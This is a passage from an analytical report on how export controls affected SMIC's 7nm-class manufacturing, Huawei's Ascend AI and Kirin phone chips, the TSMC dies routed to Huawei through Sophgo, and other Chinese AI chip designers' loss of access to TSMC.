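The extra steps also make production slower and more expensive. TSMC says it uses EUV because it requires fewer masking layers and gives better control of variation. Patel and colleagues put the number of lithography layers in SMIC's 7nm process at more than 60, about 40 of them critical. They estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography accounts for about 30% of the total cost of such a process, so a wafer would cost up to about 20% more, before counting the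 chips lost to additional defects.

The effect on production time is harder to quantify because SMIC does not publish how long a wafer spends in its factory. Each additional exposure adds coating, etching, cleaning and measuring steps, and a wafer may have to wait for a free machine at each one. Corrected versions of a chip therefore also take longer to arrive.

### SMIC's scanners and the controls on them

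In September 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 of ASML's advanced immersion scanners, the machines that expose wafers, and had more on order, including the NXT:1980Fi. They had also heard that SMIC's first 7nm plant would have 15 immersion scanners by mid-2024. These figures are secondhand and three years old, but the type of machine fits what SMIC has produced.

Governments have based their restrictions on scanner models because the models differ in overlay error. A 7nm process can tolerate an overlay error of 3.5nm on the finished wafer, and a 5nm process only 2.4nm, according to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*. ASML's NXT:1980Di meets the 7nm requirement, but the 5nm requirement calls for the newer NXT:2000i. Raaijmakers (2021) reported that overlay error fell to 1.4nm on the NXT:2000i and 1nm on its successor, the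 NXT:2050i.

Patel and colleagues disagreed that this would stop SMIC, arguing that the 1980i series was accurate enough for 5nm at acceptable yields. ASML's requirement may overstate the problem for SMIC, because ASML designed the NXT:2000i partly to match the accuracy of EUV machines working on the same wafers, and SMIC has no EUV machines. A factory can also send a wafer back to the same scanner for its critical layers, which reduces the error but makes production harder to schedule. N+3 doesn't show who is right, since its density is still short of 5nm.

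SMIC was already producing 7nm chips when the rules on DUV scanners came in. The Dutch government began requiring export licences for the NXT:2000i and newer models in September 2023, which left the 1980i series available. The United States extended its controls in October 2023 to 1970i and 1980i machines bound for advanced Chinese plants, and the Dutch government took over the licensing of these models in September 2024. SMIC kept the machines it already had, but the rules made maintenance more important, since scanners need regular service and spare parts. In 2023 Patel and colleagues were already urging governments to restrict servicing.

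Besides scanners, self-aligned patterning relies heavily on deposition and etching machines. Most of those that work for 7nm can plausibly also serve a 28nm process, which the controls don't restrict. Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC bought equipment for "28nm" production and used it for 7nm, and that US officials did too little to check. Because so many machines could serve both processes, the allegation is hard to test from outside, and any rule based on the buyer's stated purpose is hard to enforce.

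Controls aimed at SMIC's own plants may also miss chips that other companies make with its processes. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC, on the Chinese government's instructions, is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, part of the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong.

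## What did Huawei change to make its chips at SMIC, and what performance did it lose?

HiSilicon had designed its Ascend 910 AI processor and Kirin 9000 phone processor for TSMC processes that SMIC could not match. SMIC's N+2 process fits about a third fewer transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's N5, so HiSilicon had to make its chips larger, put fewer circuits on them, or do both.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that the speed of an AI processor's logic die depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run and how well the chip keeps them supplied with data. SMIC's process limited the number and speed of the units. The supply of data depends more on memory and the links between dies, which HiSilicon could improve without a better foundry process.

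### The Ascend processors from 2019 to 2026

Huawei (2019) launched the Ascend 910 on 23 August 2019, calling it the world's most powerful AI processor. The launch figures, repeated by Dataversity, were 256 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) on 16-bit numbers, 512 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, and a maximum power of 310 watts. The package held a compute die called Virtuvian, an input-output die called Nimbus V3 and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

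| Chip | Date | Process | Compute dies | Active matrix cores | Peak teraflops (16-bit) | HBM | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | TSMC N7+ | 1, with a separate input-output die | more than the 910B | 256 | 4 stacks | 310 W |
| Ascend 910B | late 2022 at the earliest | SMIC N+1 or N+2 | 1, considerably larger than the 910's | fewer than the 910 | 80 to 130 above the 910 | – | – |
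| Ascend 910C | 2024 | SMIC N+2 | 2 | 48 | about 780 | 8 stacks, about 128 GB | about 1,460 W with its share of the system |
| Ascend 950 generation | 2026 (roadmap) | – | – | – | below the 910C | – | – |

The 910C's speed, memory and power figures are the totals for CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system with 384 of these processors, divided by 384. The power figure therefore includes each processor's share of the network and the other chips, so it isn't comparable with the 910's 310 watts.

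### Why the 910B has fewer cores

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the 910B has fewer active AI cores than the 910, although the core design appears very similar. It suggested that Huawei may have kept the die a similar size but had to disable some cores because SMIC's yield was low. Alternatively, Huawei may have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips from each of SMIC's scarce 7nm wafers.

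Photographs show that the 910B's compute die is considerably larger than the 910's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The article suggests two possible causes. Transistor density may be much lower at SMIC, or HiSilicon may have enlarged the cores so much that it had to give some up. The article describes the second as unlikely.

SMIC's lower density probably explains only part of the growth. Based on the density TSMC claimed for N7+, an unchanged design would take up to a fifth more area on SMIC's N+1. If SMIC used N+2, which has unusually large memory cells, the on-chip memory may have grown more than the logic.

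The cores must have changed as well. The 910B has fewer cores than the 910, but CSET puts its peak rate 80 teraflops higher, so each core must do more work, through a faster clock or more arithmetic units.

Other changes came from Huawei's product plans. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a Huawei paper, each compute die in the newer processors has seven high-speed transceivers for linking many processors into one system, and a separate interface to a conventional network. The 910 had a separate die for input and output. Transceivers are largely analogue circuits, which shrink little on a denser process, so putting them on the compute die would also have made it larger. The newer cores also handle BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to train large language models.

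*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that most 910B and 910C processors contain dies made by TSMC, so the photographs and tests behind all these inferences may not show SMIC's silicon. If the photographed 910B die came from TSMC, its size is evidence of HiSilicon's design choices but not of SMIC's density.

### Why the 910C has two dies

The 910C doubles the silicon in the package by using two identical compute dies. They share eight memory stacks and exchange data over a fast link inside the package. Each die has 24 cores for matrix multiplication and 48 smaller cores for other arithmetic.

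Sources disagree on whether the Ascend 910C uses a new die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes the die as a more sophisticated version of the one in the 910B, made on SMIC's second 7nm-class process. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count the same TSMC-made dies as usable in either chip, which suggests that the 910C is essentially two 910B dies in one package. Each die contributes about 390 teraflops, roughly 50% more than the whole Ascend 910 of 2019.

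Using two dies instead of one larger die keeps each within the lithography machine's size limit. It also improves yield, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues attribute SMIC's low yields partly to the size of the Ascend die. Using an existing die twice also saves the time and masks that a new, larger design would need.

But HiSilicon might have chosen a two-die design even at TSMC, with faster dies. AMD, which has full access to TSMC, also builds AI processors from several compute dies.

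The Ascend 950 generation is harder to interpret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that the next chip on Huawei's own roadmap, due in 2026, is less powerful than the best one it already sold, and presents this as evidence that export controls are holding Huawei back. But a package's total performance doesn't show how good each die is. A processor with a single 600-teraflop die would be slower than the two-die 910C, even though its die would be much better.

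### The phone chips

Huawei's phone processors went through a similar change, and more independent testers have measured them.

| Chip | Year | Process | Die area | AI cores | Comparable chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | 2020 | TSMC N5 | about 105 mm² | two large, one small | – |
| Kirin 9000S | 2023 | SMIC N+2 | 107 mm² | one large, one small | Qualcomm flagships one to two years old |
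| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | SMIC N+3 | about 140 mm² | one large, two small | Android flagships about three years old |

When N+3 made more room, HiSilicon added a small AI core instead of restoring the large one it had cut on N+2. The Kirin 9030 also has about 30% more area than the 9000S, and its predecessor on N+2, the 9020, was already almost as large as the 9030.

Ahmad and Wagner found that HiSilicon used nearly all the density it gained with N+3 to add circuits. The medium-sized processor cores shrank by about 22%, which made room for a fourth core and larger caches. The graphics units shrank by about 28%, and HiSilicon increased their number from four to six.

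The Kirin 9030 Pro probably has nine cores, one more than the Kirin 9000 had in 2020. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes a chip whose nine cores run 14 threads, meaning that some cores work on two streams of instructions at once. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* instead lists 14 cores, and infers that Huawei found a way to add cores without using much more power.

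### One Arm core on two processes

Most comparisons between Huawei's chips and others mix the quality of the manufacturing process with the quality of the design. The Kirin 9000S allows a cleaner comparison of processes because, although its large cores are Huawei's own, its small ones are the Cortex-A510, a design licensed from Arm. Qualcomm used the same small core in its 2022 Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which Samsung made on 4LPX, a process two generations newer in name than SMIC's.

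Patel and colleagues reported in 2023 that the A510 cores in the two chips were "effectively on par" in performance and power consumption. They took this as a sign that N+2 was better than most Western observers believed.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits of this result, attributing part of it to poor yield at Samsung and good yield at SMIC. When too few chips pass their tests, a manufacturer can loosen the limits and sell chips that are slower or use more power. Phones with the Snapdragon chip differed from one another by at least 10% under the same conditions. Samsung's 4LPX was therefore a weak comparison, and matching it doesn't mean matching TSMC's N5, the process HiSilicon had lost access to.

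The A510 is also a small core for light work, so it tests a process only at modest clock speeds. The large cores in a phone run much faster and depend more on the quality of the transistors. Companies that license the same core share its logic but do their own layout, which may have hidden some of the difference between the processes. The test makes it unlikely that N+2 was a poor process for small, slow cores, but it shows little else.

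### How much of the gap comes from the process

The large cores have no identical version on another process, so the effects of design and process can only be separated roughly. A core's speed is the work it does per clock cycle multiplied by its clock rate. Work per cycle depends mainly on the design, while the clock rate a core can reach at a given power depends heavily on the process.

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core, which runs at 2.75 GHz, with several others. The large core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip, does 35% more work per cycle and is 57% faster overall at a similar 4.5 watts. The remaining factor of 1.16 (1.57 / 1.35) comes from the M1's higher clock rate, so work per cycle accounts for about two thirds of the gap and clock rate for the rest.

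Clock speed accounts for more of the gap between Huawei's core and newer ones. Apple's M5 core does 60% more work per cycle than Huawei's and is 2.7 times as fast overall, so its clock is 1.7 times as fast, which accounts for about half of the gap. Arm's C1 Ultra does 45% more work per cycle and is twice as fast overall, so its clock is about 1.4 times as fast.

These shares probably understate how much performance Huawei loses by using SMIC's process. Ahmad and Wagner point out that denser processes let Apple and Qualcomm use more transistors for wider cores and larger caches, which raise the work done per cycle. Part of the apparent design gap is therefore a shortage of transistors. But TSMC made both the M1 and the Kirin 9000 on N5, so HiSilicon would still have trailed Apple in 2020 with cores no better than its current ones.

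The difference in power is larger than the difference in speed. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. This comparison favors Apple, because a core running near its top speed uses power less efficiently than one designed to save it, so the M1 comparison at equal power is fairer.

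Only some cores became more efficient when Huawei moved from N+2 to N+3. The small cores of the Kirin 9030 do 45% more integer work per watt than those of the 9020, but the medium cores do 7% less because their power consumption rose faster than their speed. Neither kind could hold its rated maximum frequency in testing, which Ahmad and Wagner read as a sign of limits on heat, power or stability.

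The graphics processor improved most. It is 70% to 79% faster than the 9020's in two standard tests, close to the 67% expected from two additional units and an 11% higher clock. The graphics processors in Qualcomm's and MediaTek's current flagship chips are still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast.

### Ascend and Nvidia chips in inference

The 910C's peak speed rating is about a third of that of Blackwell, Nvidia's 2025-generation AI processor. Measurements on real workloads are scarcer, and the most detailed come from Huawei.

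*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 Ascend processors. In the prefill phase, the chips process the whole prompt. In the decode phase, they produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper compares the Ascend results with figures that others had published for Nvidia's H100 and H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

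| Tokens per second, per processor | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100 running SGLang, an open-source serving program | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's production service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decode. Compared with DeepSeek's test profile on the H800, it reached 72% of the speed in prefill and 84% in decode. Its small lead over DeepSeek's production service means little, because a live service has to handle uneven demand.

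The systems in the table are only roughly comparable, and nobody ran them all side by side. The Ascend decode test used batches of 96 requests, while the H100 and the H800 profile used 128, and larger batches usually raise total output. The Ascend system was also quicker for each user, at 49.4 milliseconds per token against about 55.6 for the H100. The Ascend and H100 tests both assumed that the model could correctly guess one additional token 70% of the time.

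Huawei's paper also divides each result by the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The Ascend leads on this measure, with 1.29 tokens per second per teraflop in decode against 1.10 for the H100. This is a poor measure of efficiency in decode, where memory often limits speed. When it does, a chip with a lower peak arithmetic rate gets a better ratio without producing tokens any faster.

The paper's tests of single operations are more useful because they separate the effects of software and hardware. On the model's attention calculation, the Ascend die reached 65.4% of its peak rate and the H800 reached 66.7%. When memory bandwidth was the limit, the Ascend used 84.1% of it and the H800 used 89.6%. Huawei's software therefore uses its chip nearly as fully as DeepSeek's uses Nvidia's, at least for one model that Huawei's engineers had tuned carefully, so most of the shortfall is in the hardware.

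The 910C package has two compute dies and the H100 package has one, so each Ascend die produced less than half as many tokens as the Nvidia die. The H100 also dates from 2022, two years before the 910C.

Huawei also had to adapt the model. DeepSeek's models use an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend doesn't support, so the engineers converted most of the calculation to 8-bit integers. The converted model lost little accuracy, scoring within one point of DeepSeek's own service on 14 of 16 benchmarks.

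### Training results

There is less evidence on training. TechInsights found that the original Ascend 910, made by TSMC, had a peak rate within 20% of that of Nvidia's 2020 processor, the A100. On the industry benchmark MLPerf, a cluster of 512 Ascends training the image-recognition model ResNet-50 reached about 90% of the score of a cluster of 512 A100s.

TechRadar's *Huawei claimed that its AI chip is faster than Nvidia's A100* reports a Huawei executive's claim that the 910B reaches 80% of the A100's efficiency when training large language models and beats it by 20% in some other tests. Company claims like this are usually based on tests run under favourable conditions.

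The two results concern different models, so they don't show that the chip got worse, but they do suggest that the redesign did little to help Huawei catch up with Nvidia. The 910B's performance relative to a 2020 Nvidia chip was about the same as the 910's, and by then Nvidia was selling the newer H100.

Peak speed and benchmark scores also leave out reliability and software, which matter more in training because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. They don't say how much of the delay came from the chips and how much from software written for Nvidia's chips.

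### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for slower chips mainly by connecting more of them. CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C processors and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng server processors into one system that fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell processors.

The connections matter because large models don't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its 256 specialised sub-networks, or experts. Huawei's engineers gave each expert its own die and spread the decode work over 320 dies. Every token then travels between dies many times, and a slow network would leave the processors idle.

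CloudMatrix connects all its processors through the same network. According to Huawei's paper, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and messages take less than a microsecond longer. Across 256 dies, sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on an H800 cluster, and collecting the results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. But the H800 cluster used a conventional network, and the paper includes no test of an NVL72.

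Patel and colleagues estimate the total at 300 petaflops (300,000 teraflops), almost double the NVL72's, with 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. They consider Huawei's design for connecting processors arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia's and AMD's products at the time, although the chips were a generation behind.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the cluster's power draw at 559 kilowatts, against 145 for Nvidia's NVL72. That is 1.87 watts per teraflop, compared with 0.81. Enough NVL72 systems to supply the same 300 petaflops would draw about 243 kilowatts, so Huawei's customers pay for roughly 316 more. Patel and colleagues give slightly worse ratios for Huawei, at 4.1 times the power overall and 2.5 times the power per calculation.

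SMIC's process accounts for only some of CloudMatrix's power consumption. The system also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, because copper cables can't carry such fast signals between distant racks. Nvidia considered a similar optical system with 256 processors in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable. With faster chips, Huawei would need fewer of them and could place them closer together, so the slower dies indirectly cause some of the network's power consumption.

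Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon but not power, since it has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. Each CloudMatrix system also needs a lot of silicon, with 768 compute dies. Linking more chips can therefore make up for slower chips only if there are enough of them.

### How much time Huawei lost

The loss of time is easier to date than the loss of speed:

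- September 2020: TSMC stops shipping to Huawei.
- July 2021: the first 7nm-class chips from SMIC, for bitcoin mining, reach customers.
- Late 2022 at the earliest: Huawei has the 910B, going by CSET's estimate that the redesign and the move to Chinese production took at least two years.
- August 2023: Huawei sells its first phone with a 7nm-class processor from SMIC, the Kirin 9000S.
- 2024: the 910C becomes Huawei's leading AI processor.
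- 2025: the Kirin 9030 appears on N+3.
- 2026: the roadmap date for the Ascend 950 generation.

Almost three years passed between the cut-off and the Kirin 9000S. During that time Huawei used Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones, but export rules limited them to 4G. Not all of the delay was spent redesigning the chip for SMIC, because SMIC had no 7nm-class process on the market for most of the first year, and HiSilicon also changed the processor cores and graphics. The delay was about as long as IBM's three years with Power10, which also included a redesign.

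The delay also lasted beyond the first new chip. The Kirin 9030 of 2025 uses a less dense process than the Kirin 9000 did five years earlier. Huawei's AI processors fell further behind Nvidia's, from within 20% of the A100's peak speed to a third of Blackwell's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Those figures compare company roadmaps, so they depend on both companies delivering what they promised. They also reflect Nvidia's progress, which would have put pressure on HiSilicon even if TSMC still made its chips.

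Huawei plans to catch up by stacking dies, using a method it calls LogicFolding. HiSilicon splits one block of logic across two or more dies and bonds them face to face, which shortens the longest wires. According to TechSoda, Huawei claims that this raises transistor density by 55% and power efficiency by 41% without a new process. Huawei has also published measurements comparing its upcoming Kirin 2026 phone chip with the 9030 Pro.

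Huawei's density claims count all the transistors above a given area of the package, so they aren't comparable with a foundry's figures for a single layer. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei wants to raise the clock of its fastest core from 2.75 GHz to about 5 GHz by 2031. Huawei has run cores at 3.1 and 3.39 GHz in its laboratories, but their power consumption is unknown.

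## How did TSMC-made dies reach Huawei after the ban?

TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei in September 2020, yet researchers who opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C years later found dies that TSMC had made. The best-supported explanation is that a smaller Chinese designer, Sophgo, ordered the dies in its own name and passed them to Huawei. Sophgo denies any dealings with Huawei, and Huawei denies receiving any TSMC chips since the 2020 rules took effect. Huawei's stock of these dies, often called the die bank, supplied much of its AI processor production in 2024 and 2025, so the Ascend is weaker evidence of what SMIC can make than it first appears.

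### The orders at TSMC

Xiamen Sophgo Technologies, a fabless designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining machine seller Bitmain, had its own AI chip business. PhoneArena's *Chinese firm whose chip was found in Huawei's AI processor* reports that Sophgo worked with local governments and state-owned companies such as China Telecom, and that Chinese universities and police stations bought AI chips from Sophgo and Bitmain. An order from Sophgo for an AI die would therefore not have looked odd in itself. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so TSMC did not need a licence merely because Sophgo was the customer.

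In a 2026 letter to the head of BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers in 2023 and 2024 as if the chips were its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. He took the sum from an April 2025 report by Patel and colleagues, so the letter does not independently confirm it. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites unnamed industry sources who described similar proxy orders soon after the affair became public.

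Sophgo only had to order the compute die from TSMC, because Huawei could obtain the other parts of the Ascend 910 elsewhere and have another company assemble them. Tom's Hardware argued in October 2024 that the package was too complex for Huawei to have hidden its design from TSMC by using an intermediary, but a foundry may never see the product that its customer's dies go into.

### The teardown of October 2024

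On 18 October 2024, TSMC responded to a report in The Information, a US news site, that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made phone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC said it obeyed export controls and would act promptly if it had reason to suspect a problem, according to Taipei Times (2024). Four days later, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei accelerator and found an Ascend 910B made by TSMC. It cited people familiar with the teardown because TechInsights had not made its report public.

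TSMC told Bloomberg that it had "proactively communicated" with the Commerce Department and was not aware of being under investigation. The next day it said it had notified the US government, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC notifies U.S. of reported use of its chip in Huawei product* (2024). Reuters reported that TSMC did so only after the TechInsights finding. PhoneArena also reported that TechInsights told TSMC first. TSMC then told the Commerce Department, and afterward matched the die to Sophgo's design and suspended shipments to Sophgo.

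Tom's Hardware also reported that TSMC had spotted and refused Huawei's attempt to order the 910B through a proxy. If so, TSMC caught it late, because Huawei had already received finished dies.

Huawei told Bloomberg that the Ascend 910B did not exist. That is hard to believe, because a Huawei executive had publicly compared the 910B's training speed with the Nvidia A100's. Sophgo said on its website that it "has never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei".

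Another explanation at the time was that Huawei was using up dies it had bought before September 2020. Tom's Hardware raised the possibility but doubted that Huawei had held enough of them to sell more than half a million processors in one year. The 910B's compute die also differs from that of the original 910, which TSMC had made before the ban. The strongest evidence against old stock is in TSMC's 2024 annual report, which states that in October the company told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have been diverted to a restricted entity. TSMC would have had no such diversion to report if Huawei had bought the dies directly.

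In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China chips made at 7nm or more advanced nodes that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List, and BIS introduced new checks on foundries' customers.

### The investigation of TSMC

US rules could have caught the orders in two ways. TSMC needs a licence to make chips for Huawei, but that rule depends on what TSMC knows about where the chips are going. It also needs a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China, whoever the final user is. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this chip for a company headquartered in China, because it was designed for AI applications and there was a risk it would be diverted to Huawei (Reuters, carried by Claims Journal, 2025).

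TSMC says in its annual report that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can see of the final product and its user. This is a better defence against the charge of supplying Huawei than against Heim's criticism, because TSMC had the die's layout. Customers could lie about a chip's specifications, as Moolenaar points out, but they could not hide its size. Epoch AI estimates that each compute die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, more than three quarters of the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and few kinds of chip are that big.

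The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, which implies sales of at least $500 million. The Commerce Department had taken no public action by then. It usually starts a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

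In August 2026, Moolenaar still described TSMC's $1 billion penalty as potential. Patel and colleagues had written in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", and Notebookcheck had reported that it had been fined, but the record of other fines supports Moolenaar. BIS fined Applied Materials about $252 million in February 2026 for sending chipmaking machines worth $126 million to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in the agency's history. Seagate's $300 million fine in 2023, for selling hard drives to Huawei, was larger, so if TSMC had already been fined $1 billion, the Applied Materials penalty would have ranked third.

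BIS fined Applied Materials the legal maximum of twice the transaction value, so it has been willing to use the full formula. TSMC's case is more awkward politically because the company promised in March 2025 to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and the US and Taiwanese governments were about to renegotiate their trade terms. That may help explain the delay, but it is a guess.

### How many dies Huawei received

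Two estimates from April 2025 put the number of dies near three million. Heim, speaking to Reuters, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the design Sophgo ordered, and inferred that they had likely ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimated 2.9 million dies, which they said was enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two.

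The $500 million Sophgo is said to have paid provides a rough check on the estimate of 2.9 million dies. About 80 whole dies of 665 square millimetres fit on a standard 300mm wafer, so 2.9 million dies need at least 36,000 wafers, at no more than $14,000 each. If a third of the dies failed, the price would be about $9,000. Both are believable prices for a 7nm-class wafer. A total of 300,000 dies would imply more than $130,000 a wafer, and 10 million only about $4,000. The estimate is therefore about the right size if the $500 million is right, though Patel and colleagues may have worked out one number from the other.

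In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out by about June 2026. In December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote that China would now have to rely on domestic production of the 910C.

Huawei also seems to have designed its next chip, the Ascend 950, for when its stock of TSMC-made dies ran out. According to Epoch AI, the 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each die in the 910C. Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC, so it thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield.

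### The teardowns of 2025

TechInsights also examined the 910C, and announced on 25 August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the chip (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that in October TechInsights said it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, together with components from Samsung and SK Hynix. The high-bandwidth memory was of an older generation.

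TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", according to Notebookcheck. This reply served TSMC's interest, since it meant the 910C was not evidence of a new breach. It also supports the view that the 910C is two 910B compute dies in one package.

Patel and colleagues had already written in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of both processors, and that every sample contained TSMC dies. The samples are physical evidence that Huawei used TSMC dies, but they may not be typical of everything it sold.

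### What the die bank does to the evidence about SMIC

Ascend shipments in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of SMIC's output, because the 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have been enough for all of them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Each 910C has two dies, so these shipments required between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies.

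SMIC also made some of the dies, and some dies fail during packaging, so the real split between TSMC and SMIC is unknown. Patel and colleagues include SMIC's dies in their totals but say Huawei's production would have been much lower without the die bank.

The die bank also means the Ascend's benchmark results may not show how much performance HiSilicon lost by moving to SMIC. The Kirin phone processors are better evidence because SMIC made them.

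It is still unclear whether HiSilicon laid out the same processor for both TSMC and SMIC. Patel and colleagues treat SMIC as a second source of dies for the 910B and 910C. If they are right, either foundry could make the processor, but HiSilicon had to do the physical design twice.

The dates give some support to the idea that HiSilicon designed the 910B for SMIC and then took the design to TSMC. PhoneArena puts the 910B's launch in 2022, before the Sophgo orders, which Moolenaar dates to 2023 and 2024. If both dates are right, the first 910Bs did not come from those orders, and SMIC most likely made them. Moving the design to TSMC would have been easier than the earlier move from TSMC to SMIC, because HiSilicon had years of experience with TSMC's 7nm-class processes. After 2020, though, it would have needed Sophgo or someone else to get current design files.

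A weaker but possible reading is that HiSilicon gave two different dies the same product name, with different numbers of working cores or different clock speeds. Measuring a confirmed SMIC-made 910B beside a TSMC-made one would settle the question and be the cleanest test of SMIC's process on a large AI chip.

### Claims about Huawei's other chips

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues said they believed that TSMC was also making Huawei chips other than the Ascend. These were the Kunpeng 930 server processor, made on a 5nm process, and the switches that connect processors in the CloudMatrix 384 system. They believed that Huawei had ordered the switches through shell companies and was stockpiling them.

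The claim matters because a 5nm process is denser than any SMIC has in production. Every server processor or switch chip made at TSMC would also free SMIC capacity for Ascend dies.

There is little evidence from other sources. Moolenaar writes that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over concerns like those about Sophgo, which suggests that Sophgo may not have been the only suspected intermediary. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues had mentioned a rumour of another one but could not verify it. TSMC denies in general terms having supplied Huawei since September 2020, but it said the same about the period when Sophgo was its customer. Its reply to the 2025 teardown concerned only the Ascend die.

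Neither Moolenaar's letter nor a July 2026 letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), mentions Kunpeng processors or switches. Both were urging BIS to enforce its checks on foundries, and a second case of diversion, on a more advanced process, would have helped their argument. The omission is only weak evidence against the claim. But the claim rests on one research firm's belief, whereas in the Sophgo case TSMC itself reported a possible diversion to the authorities.

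## How did other Chinese AI chip designers lose TSMC?

The 2020 rules applied only to Huawei and its affiliates, so other Chinese designers of AI processors, including Biren, Cambricon and Moore Threads, could keep ordering chips from TSMC. They lost that access in stages between October 2022 and November 2026. BIS limited the speed of the chips that foreign foundries could supply to China, regardless of who designed them. It also put individual designers on the Entity List, which blocks a company's orders even for chips under the speed limit. Designers who stayed off the list and under the limit could still legally order from TSMC until 19 November 2026.

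### The speed limit of October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, released on 7 October 2022, created a new category of controlled goods, 3A090, for chips above a certain performance and required a licence to send them to China. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) notes that the rule also added two new versions of the FDPR and widened the Entity List version.

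The FDPR for advanced computing chips extended the licence requirement to chips made abroad if the foundry's equipment met much the same condition as in the 2020 Huawei rule. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), making advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, so the condition covered every foundry a Chinese designer might have wanted to use.

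Under the 2022 definition, a chip needed a licence only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell the H800 in China, and a Chinese designer could also stay below the limit by slowing down a chip's links to other chips.

TSMC stopped making chips for Biren, a Shanghai start-up, in the same month. Biren was not on the Entity List, so TSMC's only reason to stop was the new performance limit. Under the rule, the foundry had to decide whether a customer's chip was over the limit, relying largely on what the customer told it.

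### The Entity Listings of 2022 and 2023

A foundry can check a customer's name against the Entity List much more easily than it can check the customer's chip. BIS added Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI processors, to the list in December 2022, and Biren and the graphics processor designer Moore Threads in October 2023. The October listings covered 13 entities, including subsidiaries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

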